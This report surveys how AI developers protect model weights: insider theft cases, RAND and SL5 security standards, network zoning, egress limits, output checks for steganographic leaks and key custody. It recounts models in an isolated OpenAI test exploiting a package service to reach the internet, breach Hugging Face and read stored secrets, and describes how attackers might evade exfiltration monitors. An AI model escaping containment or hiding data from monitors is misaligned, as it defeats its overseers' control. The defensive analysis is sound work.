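xAI has brought a civil case against Xuechen Li, a former engineer. Li joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to components across its entire technology stack, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI alleges that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of xAI's "entire code base". According to NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*, xAI also says that Li deleted logs and signed a statement that he had returned or deleted all company data, and that its security team noticed irregularities only later, in a routine check.

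At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue a temporary restraining order and raised concerns about a potential criminal case. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose trade secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets. The ruling did not decide xAI's claims against Li.

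Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October for allegedly installing it, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. Prosecutors say they have since found dozens of September recordings from OpenAI on his computer, many of which include discussion of "what may be trade secrets", and a photograph of a confidential partnership document on his phone. They also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times's *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

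The indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting conversations but not with trade-secret theft or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, OpenAI said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data.

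A different control would have mattered in each case. Ding's uploads continued for about a year, so a limit on copying to personal accounts could have stopped most of them. If xAI's account is right, Li had enough access to take a great deal in a day, and his signed statement gave no protection. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room required no computer permissions, and OpenAI found it by searching the room. But the complaint alleges that Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, executives' locations and calendars. A developer that restricts access to its code but leaves such details open to every employee makes a spy's planning easier.

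OpenAI says it gradually cut off Alfozan's access while working with the FBI, then dismissed him. Closing every account at once can alert a suspect, who may then destroy evidence, but leaving accounts open gives the suspect more time to take material. A developer should decide in advance who will choose how quickly to cut off access.

### What OpenAI's staff warned about

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose article NDTV carried, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's internal openness with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

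The five people's main complaint was that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. They also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models.

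OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

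The sources are anonymous and the company has reason to sound reassuring, but the two accounts are largely compatible, since a company can guard its weights closely while letting too many people read its code and research notes. Evidence from outside the company supports the staff's concern about the repository. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers, with help from an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. If so, access to a few employees' accounts was enough to reach the repository without recruiting anyone. OpenAI said it thanked the researchers and took steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

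A start-up called Cathedral Systems said in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the accessed data included some business contact information and basic account records, which sounds less serious.

### RAND's plan for security level 3

Security level 3 is the first level on RAND's scale meant to stop insiders. Until recently, developers that wanted to reach it had to turn RAND's general recommendations into detailed requirements themselves. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in August 2026, provides a standard set of 262 controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

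RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a specific requirement that an assessor can check. For account management alone, the catalogue has separate entries for temporary accounts, accounts with special privileges, shared accounts, unusual use and disabling accounts. Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, so a developer that uses it does not have to invent its own tests or argue about what "strict access controls" means.

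The number of controls is a poor guide to how well they work, since a developer could meet 261 of them and still leave an old administrator account open. The timetable is also an estimate of what is feasible rather than a record of how long developers have taken. A company with years of forgotten permissions may spend most of the first six months sorting them out.

The framework does not guarantee protection against the leading state groups, and an employee backed by a state's money and expertise is harder to stop than one acting alone. Achieving SL3 for the weights also would not necessarily protect conversations in the developer's conference rooms.

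### When the people in charge are the risk

Administrators and executives can often change the controls meant to restrain them. An administrator can create an account or switch off an alert. An executive may have no technical access but can tell an administrator to do either, and the administrator may comply without asking why for fear of losing their job. Executives might do this to meet a launch date, to use an unreleased model for private purposes or to hide evidence from a regulator.

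Examples from outside the AI industry show how much damage trusted people can do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) cites Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who denied others administrative control over parts of its network, and Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who had access to the bureau's counterintelligence data and shared such information with an adversary state. A developer needs at least two people who can administer each critical system, so that one cannot lock out the rest, and no administrator should be able to change the access rules alone.

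For executives, the second approval has to come from outside their chain of command. If two vice-presidents both report to the chief executive, the chief executive can instruct both to approve a request. A developer could require the head of security and a member of a board committee to approve any exemption, and send a record of it to someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. Emergency access that skips the normal approval should trigger an alert to all three at once. A compliant board can still approve exemptions without scrutiny, but it would be on record as having approved them.

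Tight access restrictions can protect misconduct. If only six people may read the logs of a model's harmful behaviour, and all six owe their jobs to the same executive, the company can easily keep that behaviour quiet. Safety staff and internal auditors therefore need their own access to the relevant logs that no single executive can withdraw. Otherwise, a company could use "need to know" to keep evidence from its own staff or to punish those who talk to outside evaluators.

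AI agents that hold staff permissions need the same limits. Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat such agents as possible insiders, because models in tests have tried to sabotage work and covertly reach restricted tools. They caution that this does not prove models will do so in normal use. Each agent should have its own account, with access that expires when the task ends. An agent should not count as the second person in a two-person rule, especially if it runs on the same model as the requesting agent, since whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

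### Vetting by nationality

Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is a Saudi national, and some people would conclude that developers should keep foreigners away from the weights. Several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability, according to the Journal. The worry has some basis, because foreign governments do recruit their own citizens and can threaten their relatives back home.

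A handful of prosecutions cannot show how risk varies between nationalities, particularly if investigators look harder at people with foreign ties. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, was an American working for the FBI. Barring staff by nationality would also exclude many skilled people, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent and leading US developers employ large numbers of foreign nationals.

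Even if nationality did predict risk, excluding foreign nationals would reduce risk less than the two-person rule. Suppose for argument that 20 of the 50 access holders are foreign nationals with double the usual risk, 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%. The chance of at least one bad holder in a year is about 6.8%. Replacing all 20 with lower-risk staff reduces it to 4.9%. If they stay and the two-person rule applies, misuse requires at least two bad holders, and the chance of that is about 0.23% if the cases are independent.

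Asking staff about specific pressures is fairer and more useful than judging them by nationality, provided that the developer asks everyone. Prosecutors said that Ding had not told Google about his ties to two Chinese companies, and an undisclosed second job matters whatever the employee's nationality. Employees also need a way to report threats without losing their jobs. A researcher whose parents have been visited by the security services is less likely to report it if the company already suspects everyone from her country.

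### The cost to research

Permits and approvals take time. If 50 permit holders each make two requests a week, and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks take about 17 hours a week. If every requester also waits an hour, that is up to 100 hours of interrupted work, though most people can do something else while they wait. Applying the same procedure to 1,000 people who use the company's code would take about 330 hours of checking a week, more than eight full-time jobs.

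Laboratories racing each other are especially keen to avoid delays. Reuters reported that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". Open discussion also helps a laboratory attract researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the most demanding protections for research ideas could require years of preparation and some government support.

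Restricting access to weights slows research much less than restricting access to ideas, since few researchers ever need to copy a weights file. Restricting access to code and research notes would slow many of them every day. A developer can start by limiting who may copy weights and export logs in bulk, then use its records of delayed and refused requests to judge how far to restrict other access.

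## Isolating the systems that hold the weights

Permits and two-person approval restrain people who go through the access system. An intruder who takes over a machine can bypass that system and use the machine's network connections. Isolation removes most of those connections, so someone who breaks into an engineer's laptop still has no easy route to the weights and no fast way to copy them out.

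### Dividing the network

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and controlling the traffic between them, so that a breach of one zone does not open the others. The developer first identifies which machines need the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, running the model, fine-tuning it and studying its internals as work that requires them. Machines that do this work go into a weights zone, which excludes email, web browsers and staff laptops.

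People outside the zone still need to use the model, so the developer gives them a narrow interface that accepts text, returns text and executes no other commands.

The developer then separates the rest of its machines from one another. An illustrative layout might look like this:

| Zone | What it holds | What may enter | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights, checkpoints and the machines that use them | Prompts, approved code, screened training data | Answers and log records, up to a fixed volume |
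| Customer gateway | Accounts, prompts and answers in transit | Customers' requests | Answers to customers, prompts to the weights zone |
| Research | Code, results, less sensitive models | Approved software, answers from the weights zone | Prompts, and code for review |
| Office | Email, documents, web browsing | Ordinary internet traffic | Ordinary internet traffic, but nothing to the weights zone |
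| Logs | Records from the other zones | New records | Search results for authorised analysts |

A gateway or firewall at each crossing between zones allows only traffic on a permitted list. On an undivided network, an attacker who takes over an office laptop might connect straight to the storage that holds the weights. With zones, the attacker has to get from the office zone into the research zone, then into the weights zone through an interface that accepts only text, and then out again with the file. If each crossing stops nine attempts in ten, and the crossings fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But crossings that share software or an administrator can fail together. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites.

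Some crossings need to carry data in only one direction. A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the link points into the weights zone, approved software and training data can enter, but nothing can leave by that route. If it points out, the zone can send log records to analysts, but an intruder on the analysts' network cannot send commands back through it. Stolen data can still leave through an outward link, and poisoned data can still enter through an inward one. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening, although they concede that nobody can yet screen reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

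The developer can also separate the weights physically, by putting them in their own racks, room or building. At the extreme, it can cut the zone off from every outside network, which engineers call an air gap. People then have to carry in by hand whatever the zone needs.

### When a permitted service becomes a way out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in what OpenAI (2026) described as "a highly isolated environment". The models had no direct internet access. Their only indirect access was through an internal OpenAI service that fetched software packages from public sources for them to install. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

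OpenAI's list of permitted connections contained only one service, but that service could reach the outside world. Two earlier incidents had been warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the service to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

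A developer should judge a permitted service by everything it can connect to, and treat any unexpected use of it as a possible breach of the boundary. A package service does not need a live internet connection, because the developer can keep a local collection of approved packages and add new ones through an inward one-way link after checking them. Researchers would wait longer for updates, but the service would have no outside connection for an intruder to use. It is also worth checking what any test environment set up by a supplier can connect to, since the supplier may have misconfigured it.

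### Limiting how much can leave

Even a well-designed crossing may have a flaw that nobody has found, so the developer also limits how much data can pass through it. Egress is data leaving a protected network by any route. A limit on egress makes use of the great size of the weights, because the thief needs the whole file:

time = size / rate

The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits at eight bits to the byte. At one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, transferring them takes 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours. The table repeats the calculation for slower limits and for the two compressed versions of the model, which take up about 610 and 233 gigabytes.

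| Outbound limit | Full file, 2.1 terabytes | Four-bit version, 610 gigabytes | Smallest version, 233 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 31 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 5.6 days | 2.2 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.8 years | 1.7 years | 7.7 months |

How long a leak should take depends on how the developer would use the time. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish leaks that finish before any human can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team may catch, and leaks over months or years, after which the model may no longer be worth having. A developer can choose the minimum time first and calculate the rate limit from it. If even the smallest version of the model should take two years to leave, the limit is 233 gigabytes divided by 730 days, or about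 320 megabytes a day.

Anthropic was using a looser form of this control in 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress limits among the measures that protect its weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" in its announcement and did not give a rate. At that stage they worked partly as an alarm, because unusual outbound traffic could reveal a theft in progress, which security systems could then block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught. It also reported that setting the limits required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

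Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if nobody notices the theft. They would enforce it in hardware at the boundary of the weights zone, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a limit enforced there.

### What breaks the calculation

The table shows that compression cuts each of the listed times by a factor of about nine for a thief who accepts the smallest version. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to someone, not on the file it stores.

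A smaller model also takes less time to steal. One with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thief could copy it out in 60 days at one gigabyte a day. The thief may not need to steal a whole model. If a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps a specialised variant private, a thief can download the public version and steal only the differences, which may compress to a small file if the extra training was light.

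A limit on each connection does little if the thief can open many connections. With ten routes each carrying one gigabyte a day, the time needed to copy out the full file falls from 5.8 years to seven months, and the time for the smallest version falls from 7.7 months to 23 days. The limit has to apply to the total across all routes, including backups, log exports and links to other sites.

Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive. Taking 2.1 terabytes out of the building in an hour is an average transfer rate of 4.7 gigabits a second, faster than any limit in the table. Searches at the door, disabled data ports and escorts for visitors belong in the same plan as the firewall.

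The hardest case is a model with many customers, because its ordinary output may exceed any useful limit. Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day. The developer could not set the limit below that without turning customers away. An intruder who could replace all of that text with weights would get the full file out in 2.1 days and the smallest version in under six hours. Such a crude theft would be obvious because customers would receive nonsense, but a careful thief could hide data inside answers that read normally.

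### Checking the answers for hidden data

Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. A language model can often continue a sentence in several natural ways, so whoever controls the machine that runs it can hide a message in the choice of words.

Rinberg and colleagues devised a defence that checks a model's answers by regenerating them. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second machine with the same prompt, seed and software should pick almost exactly the same tokens. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a trusted machine reruns a random sample of them. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change a token even in answers nobody has tampered with, but only about 2% of tokens in the experiments could plausibly have come out differently. A thief who wants to escape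 notice has to hide any message within that 2%.

The researchers tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry stolen data, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. They calculated that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted machine can process the finished answer in a single pass.

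By the same calculation, a terabyte a day of ordinary output would let the thief take out at most about five gigabytes a day. At that rate, the full 2.1-terabyte file would take about 14 months, but the 233-gigabyte version would take only 47 days. This is a worst-case bound, and a real thief would probably be slower. The bound assumes that the thief controls only the machines that run the model, cannot tamper with the logs or the trusted machine, cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and has no other way to get data out.

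Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how much suspicious evidence should raise an alarm. Their paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% later. Even the lower rate can overwhelm a security team. If a rule wrongly flags one token in 10,000, then 250 honest answers of 200 tokens each will produce about five false flags on average.

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found this problem in practice. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both this study and the original. The follow-up tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the rule flagged nearly all the honest traffic on four models, and it missed every run of one simple attack.

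Their replacement combines evidence across answers into a running score, which starts at one. An answer that departs suspiciously from the rerun multiplies the score by more than one, and any other answer multiplies it by less than one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The researchers used a sample of honest traffic to set the multipliers so that an honest server has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitor runs. If customers start sending very different prompts or the developer changes the serving software, the guarantee lapses and the developer has to recalibrate the monitor.

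The new monitor caught the simple attack in every run, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It did worse against an attacker who knew the seed and could hide data where honest rounding differences were most likely. On one model it never detected this attack at any rate tested, up to 0.03 bits of stolen data per token. At that rate a thief would need about 550 trillion tokens to steal the full 2.1-terabyte file, roughly six years of output for a service that produces a terabyte of text a day. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that developers can limit this channel but cannot close it, because a server that runs a model has to produce answers.

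### The SL5 standard

The most demanding published plan for isolating weights comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able to reach security level 5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The plan's first draft, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families. Like RAND's 262 controls for level 3, they build on the NIST catalogue. The list is shorter than RAND's because it covers only the measures that take longest to prepare.

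The plan puts several "weight enclaves" inside a private outer network that has no internet connection. Each enclave sits in a single building, and its machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The enclaves exchange prompts, answers and code with the outer network, although the draft calls them air-gapped. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclaves, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

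The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding classified material. The protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and shielding against radio signals. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Only authorised staff can enter, through a pair of interlocking doors. Racks that process the weights need further shielding that cuts stray radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

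The chips that run the model have to block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they send each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial chips do not meet these requirements. They note, for example, that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that manufacturers do not design chips to withstand physical attacks.

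Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with background checks repeated every 18 months at the lowest and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

All of this takes time to arrange. A chip designer has to include security features before the design goes to the factory, so a developer that asks for them after the chips arrive has to wait for a later generation. Shielding has to go into a building during construction. Vetting staff also takes time, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top intelligence service. Developers may need government help, which could require new laws.

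The draft leaves out most of the controls that SL5 would require because it assumes that developers will add them from existing standards for high-security systems. It also has no measures specific to AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, although its authors recognise the threat and expect later versions to address it. It does not give a figure for the outbound limit or estimate the cost of the buildings, chips or staff.

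The draft does not mention outside evaluators either. Under its rules, an evaluator without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in the protected areas. The developer's own security chief would certify the building, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides real assurance. Security heads from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the work. They know these systems well, but their employers would also gain from being allowed to certify their own buildings. An independent inspector could check the building without taking anything out of it.

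### What isolation costs

A weights zone mainly burdens the researchers who study or change the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher could not try an idea, see the result and adjust the code straight away. If she normally runs ten small variations in an afternoon, and testing and signing each one takes a day, the same work takes two working weeks. The developer can recover much of that time by approving a general tool once and letting her change its settings. She can also still experiment freely on less sensitive models outside the enclaves.

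Large training runs are harder to accommodate because a developer that spreads one run over several sites needs fast links between them, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible, or may have to rely on something as slow as a daily exchange of drives.

A low outbound limit also restricts what people can learn about the model. At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte a day is roughly 250 million tokens, or 250,000 for each of 1,000 staff. That is plenty for a person reading answers but may not be enough for a team of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning traces before its answers leave the enclave. Those traces are among the best evidence of why a model did something, so safety staff and evaluators would need to read them inside the enclave to keep this anti-theft measure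 from also hiding misconduct.

A model in such a network could not serve the public, because the network has no outside connections. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research and whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold. A developer that depends on customer revenue cannot isolate its main product to the same degree, so it has to rely on segmentation, output checks and quick detection.

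Research speed matters for security too, because people look for ways around controls that stop them working. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the flaws. A developer that divides its network in advance can test which crossings between zones people need, and move slow work out of the weights zone before it becomes a bottleneck.

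The measures differ enough in cost that a developer can adopt some without the others. Mapping outbound traffic and separating the office network from the weights take ordinary engineering effort and help against criminals as well as states. Shielded buildings and custom chips make sense only if the developer expects to hold a model that a state would spend heavily to steal. These take years to prepare, so the developer has to make that judgement before the model exists. It can limit the risk by investing early in what it cannot add later, such as chip features and space for shielding, and delaying the strictest working rules until a model warrants them.

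## Encrypting weights and keeping control of the keys

A thief who copies an encrypted weights file cannot run the model without the key. Encryption lets a developer concentrate on guarding a 32-byte key instead of a two-terabyte file. But the key is harder to contain, because it is small enough to fit within any useful limit on outbound data, and someone could read it out over the phone in a couple of minutes.

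### Why weights in use are the hard case

Encryption at rest protects files on disks and backups. The developer encrypts a checkpoint before storing it, so neither somebody who steals the disk nor the storage administrator who moves the file can read it. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, where somebody might tap the cable. Both are routine, but neither protects the weights while a machine is computing with them.

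Protecting data in use is much harder. A model produces each token through billions of multiplications and additions, which combine its weights with numbers derived from the prompt. An ordinary processor or accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, that does this arithmetic quickly) needs the true values of the weights to get the right answer. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

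On an ordinary server, the weights stay readable in memory while the service runs. Anyone who controls the operating system can copy them from there, however well the developer has encrypted the disks.

Confidential computing protects that memory by using hardware to create an environment, often called an enclave, that the machine's own operator cannot read or alter. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. Cloud companies now offer ones that hold a whole virtual machine and run ordinary programs, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.

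### Starting a protected server

Suppose a developer rents a server from a cloud company and wants to run its model there without letting the company's staff copy the weights. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the server starts up as follows:

1. The server loads a program into protected memory, and the hardware computes the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. The developer has to trust the chipmaker to measure the program correctly and to keep the cloud company out of the memory.
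2. The hardware puts the fingerprint in a report, adds a public key that the program has just generated, and signs the report with a secret key of its own. This is remote attestation. The developer has to trust that nobody has obtained the signing key, because anyone who has it can forge reports.
3. The program sends the report to a key service, which checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs. The developer has to trust whoever runs the service, whoever can edit the list, and the people who reviewed and built the program.
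4. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it back. The cloud company's network carries the message, but only the program can open it. The developer relies here on the encryption and on the program keeping its private key to itself.
5. The program fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link. The developer now has to trust the accelerator's maker, and also the program, which holds everything a thief wants.

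The developer now relies on chipmakers, code reviewers and the key service to protect the weights, instead of trusting the cloud company's administrators not to touch them. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that one of the company's products uses a service run by Intel to check attestation reports, and calls that service independent. When the server also has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and checks the chip's reports.

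Reviewing the source code is not enough, because someone could add a backdoor when turning it into the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source. The developer and the cloud company can then each build the program and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's build.

### Where the key lives

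Developers commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a wrapping key. The encrypted data key can be kept in ordinary storage beside the weights. The wrapping key stays with the key service, ideally in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without releasing it. The key service must still release the data key, because the program needs it to decrypt the weights.

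With this arrangement, an attacker doesn't have to steal the wrapping key if they can get permission to use it. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at the cloud company where a developer keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service. The attacker finds the weights file, edits the key service's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the file.

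A developer can avoid relying on the cloud company by running the key service on its own machines, but it then has the difficult tasks of building the service securely and checking attestation reports correctly. It can also run the service inside a protected environment, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, although some protected environments have no permanent storage for keeping a key. For a risky model that runs only occasionally, their paper suggests keeping the key service offline until somebody needs to start the model.

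Rotation means replacing keys from time to time. Replacing the wrapping key takes moments, because the developer only has to re-encrypt the small data key. If a thief may already have the data key, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights themselves and delete every old copy. This does not protect a file that was already stolen, because the old key still opens it. A thief without the key may keep an encrypted file for years, hoping that the key leaks or the cipher is broken, so encrypted copies still need guarding.

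### Splitting a key among five holders

A hardware security module can fail or be destroyed, so somebody has to hold a backup of the wrapping key. A single holder could lose or misuse it. A threshold scheme splits the key into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it. This is similar to two-person approval for staff access, except that it is mathematically impossible to rebuild the key with fewer than *k* shares.

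Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. To split the key 42 so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, the developer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and writes the formula:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

The five holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Any three of these values determine the whole curve, including its value at zero, which is the key. The first three holders, for example, can calculate 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. If only two values are known, every possible key has a curve that fits them. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders, so that two holders learn nothing about the key.

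If three of the five shares disappear, the remaining two cannot rebuild the key. If three holders collude, they can rebuild it without permission. When each share independently has a chance *p* of going wrong in a year, the chance that at least three do is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in a year and a 1% chance of misusing it or letting a thief get it. Both figures are invented for illustration.

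| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 1% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | About 1 in 3 million | 4.9% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Five shares, all five needed | 23% | 1 in 10 billion |

Keeping five full copies of the key makes loss very unlikely but raises the risk of misuse, while requiring all five shares reduces the risk of misuse but makes loss more likely. The 3-of-5 scheme keeps both risks low, but it needs upkeep. If one share disappears and nobody replaces it, the chance of losing the key over the following year rises from 0.12% to 1.4%.

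The calculation again assumes that holders fail independently. If there is even a 0.1% chance that one event, such as an executive's order to three employees, captures three shares at once, the risk of misuse is about 100 times higher than the table shows. The holders should therefore have different employers and preferably live in different countries.

Sharing custody with outsiders affects who controls the key as well as how safe it is. When a developer and a group of outsiders divide five shares between them, one side always has at least three and can act alone. If each side has two of four shares and the scheme requires three, neither can act without the other. However, losing two shares then destroys the key, and the chance of that is the same 1.4%. A developer may reasonably worry that outside holders could stall its business. It can limit that risk by using the shares only to recover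 the wrapping key or change the key service's policy, and by letting approved servers restart without them.

The complete key exists wherever the holders combine their shares, so they should combine them inside a hardware security module or a protected environment. Doing this on an ordinary laptop would undo the benefit of splitting the key.

### What protection costs in speed

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, but each must be paired with a processor that also supports it and that anchors the attestation (*C8s*, 2026). Early tests on a single chip showed only small slowdowns. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that protection cut an H100's throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less as inputs grew longer and the chip handled more requests at once. A Stanford prototype described in *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) added less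 than 1% to response times when the model was large enough and the inputs were long.

On newer chips, the slowdown from protection depends heavily on software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced about 3% less output on all eight chips and 1.5% less on four. But a small model on a single chip produced 34 to 39% less with the standard version of a popular serving program. That program normally copies finished tokens off the chip while the next computation runs, and protection forces the chip to wait for each copy. With modified software, the loss on a single chip fell below 1% in most tests.

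The difference has a large effect on cost. A developer serving the same customers would need about 3% more chips to offset a 3% loss, but 54% more to offset a 35% loss.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) traced similar losses to the link between the processor and the accelerator. Several models on a B300 chip lost 13 to 27% by default, although one under light traffic lost only 1%. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss on one model. Loading a model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a redesigned loader. Yin and Wang had the B300 server for a limited time and ran most of these tests only once. Both Blackwell studies were also written by employees of confidential-computing companies, which benefit if the performance loss looks manageable, though the 4 to 8% loss measured by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich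 is similar to the tuned results.

None of these tests used the largest models. The biggest that Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion parameters, compared with 1.05 trillion for Mistral Large 4. Their server has about 1.5 terabytes of usable accelerator memory, enough for the 610-gigabyte version of Large 4 but not for the full 2.1-terabyte file. Serving the full file on such hardware would take at least two servers, and neither Blackwell study measured that. Protection also blocks the usual fast route between accelerators in different servers, so the data has to pass through both servers' processors, and the slowdown could be much larger than 3%.

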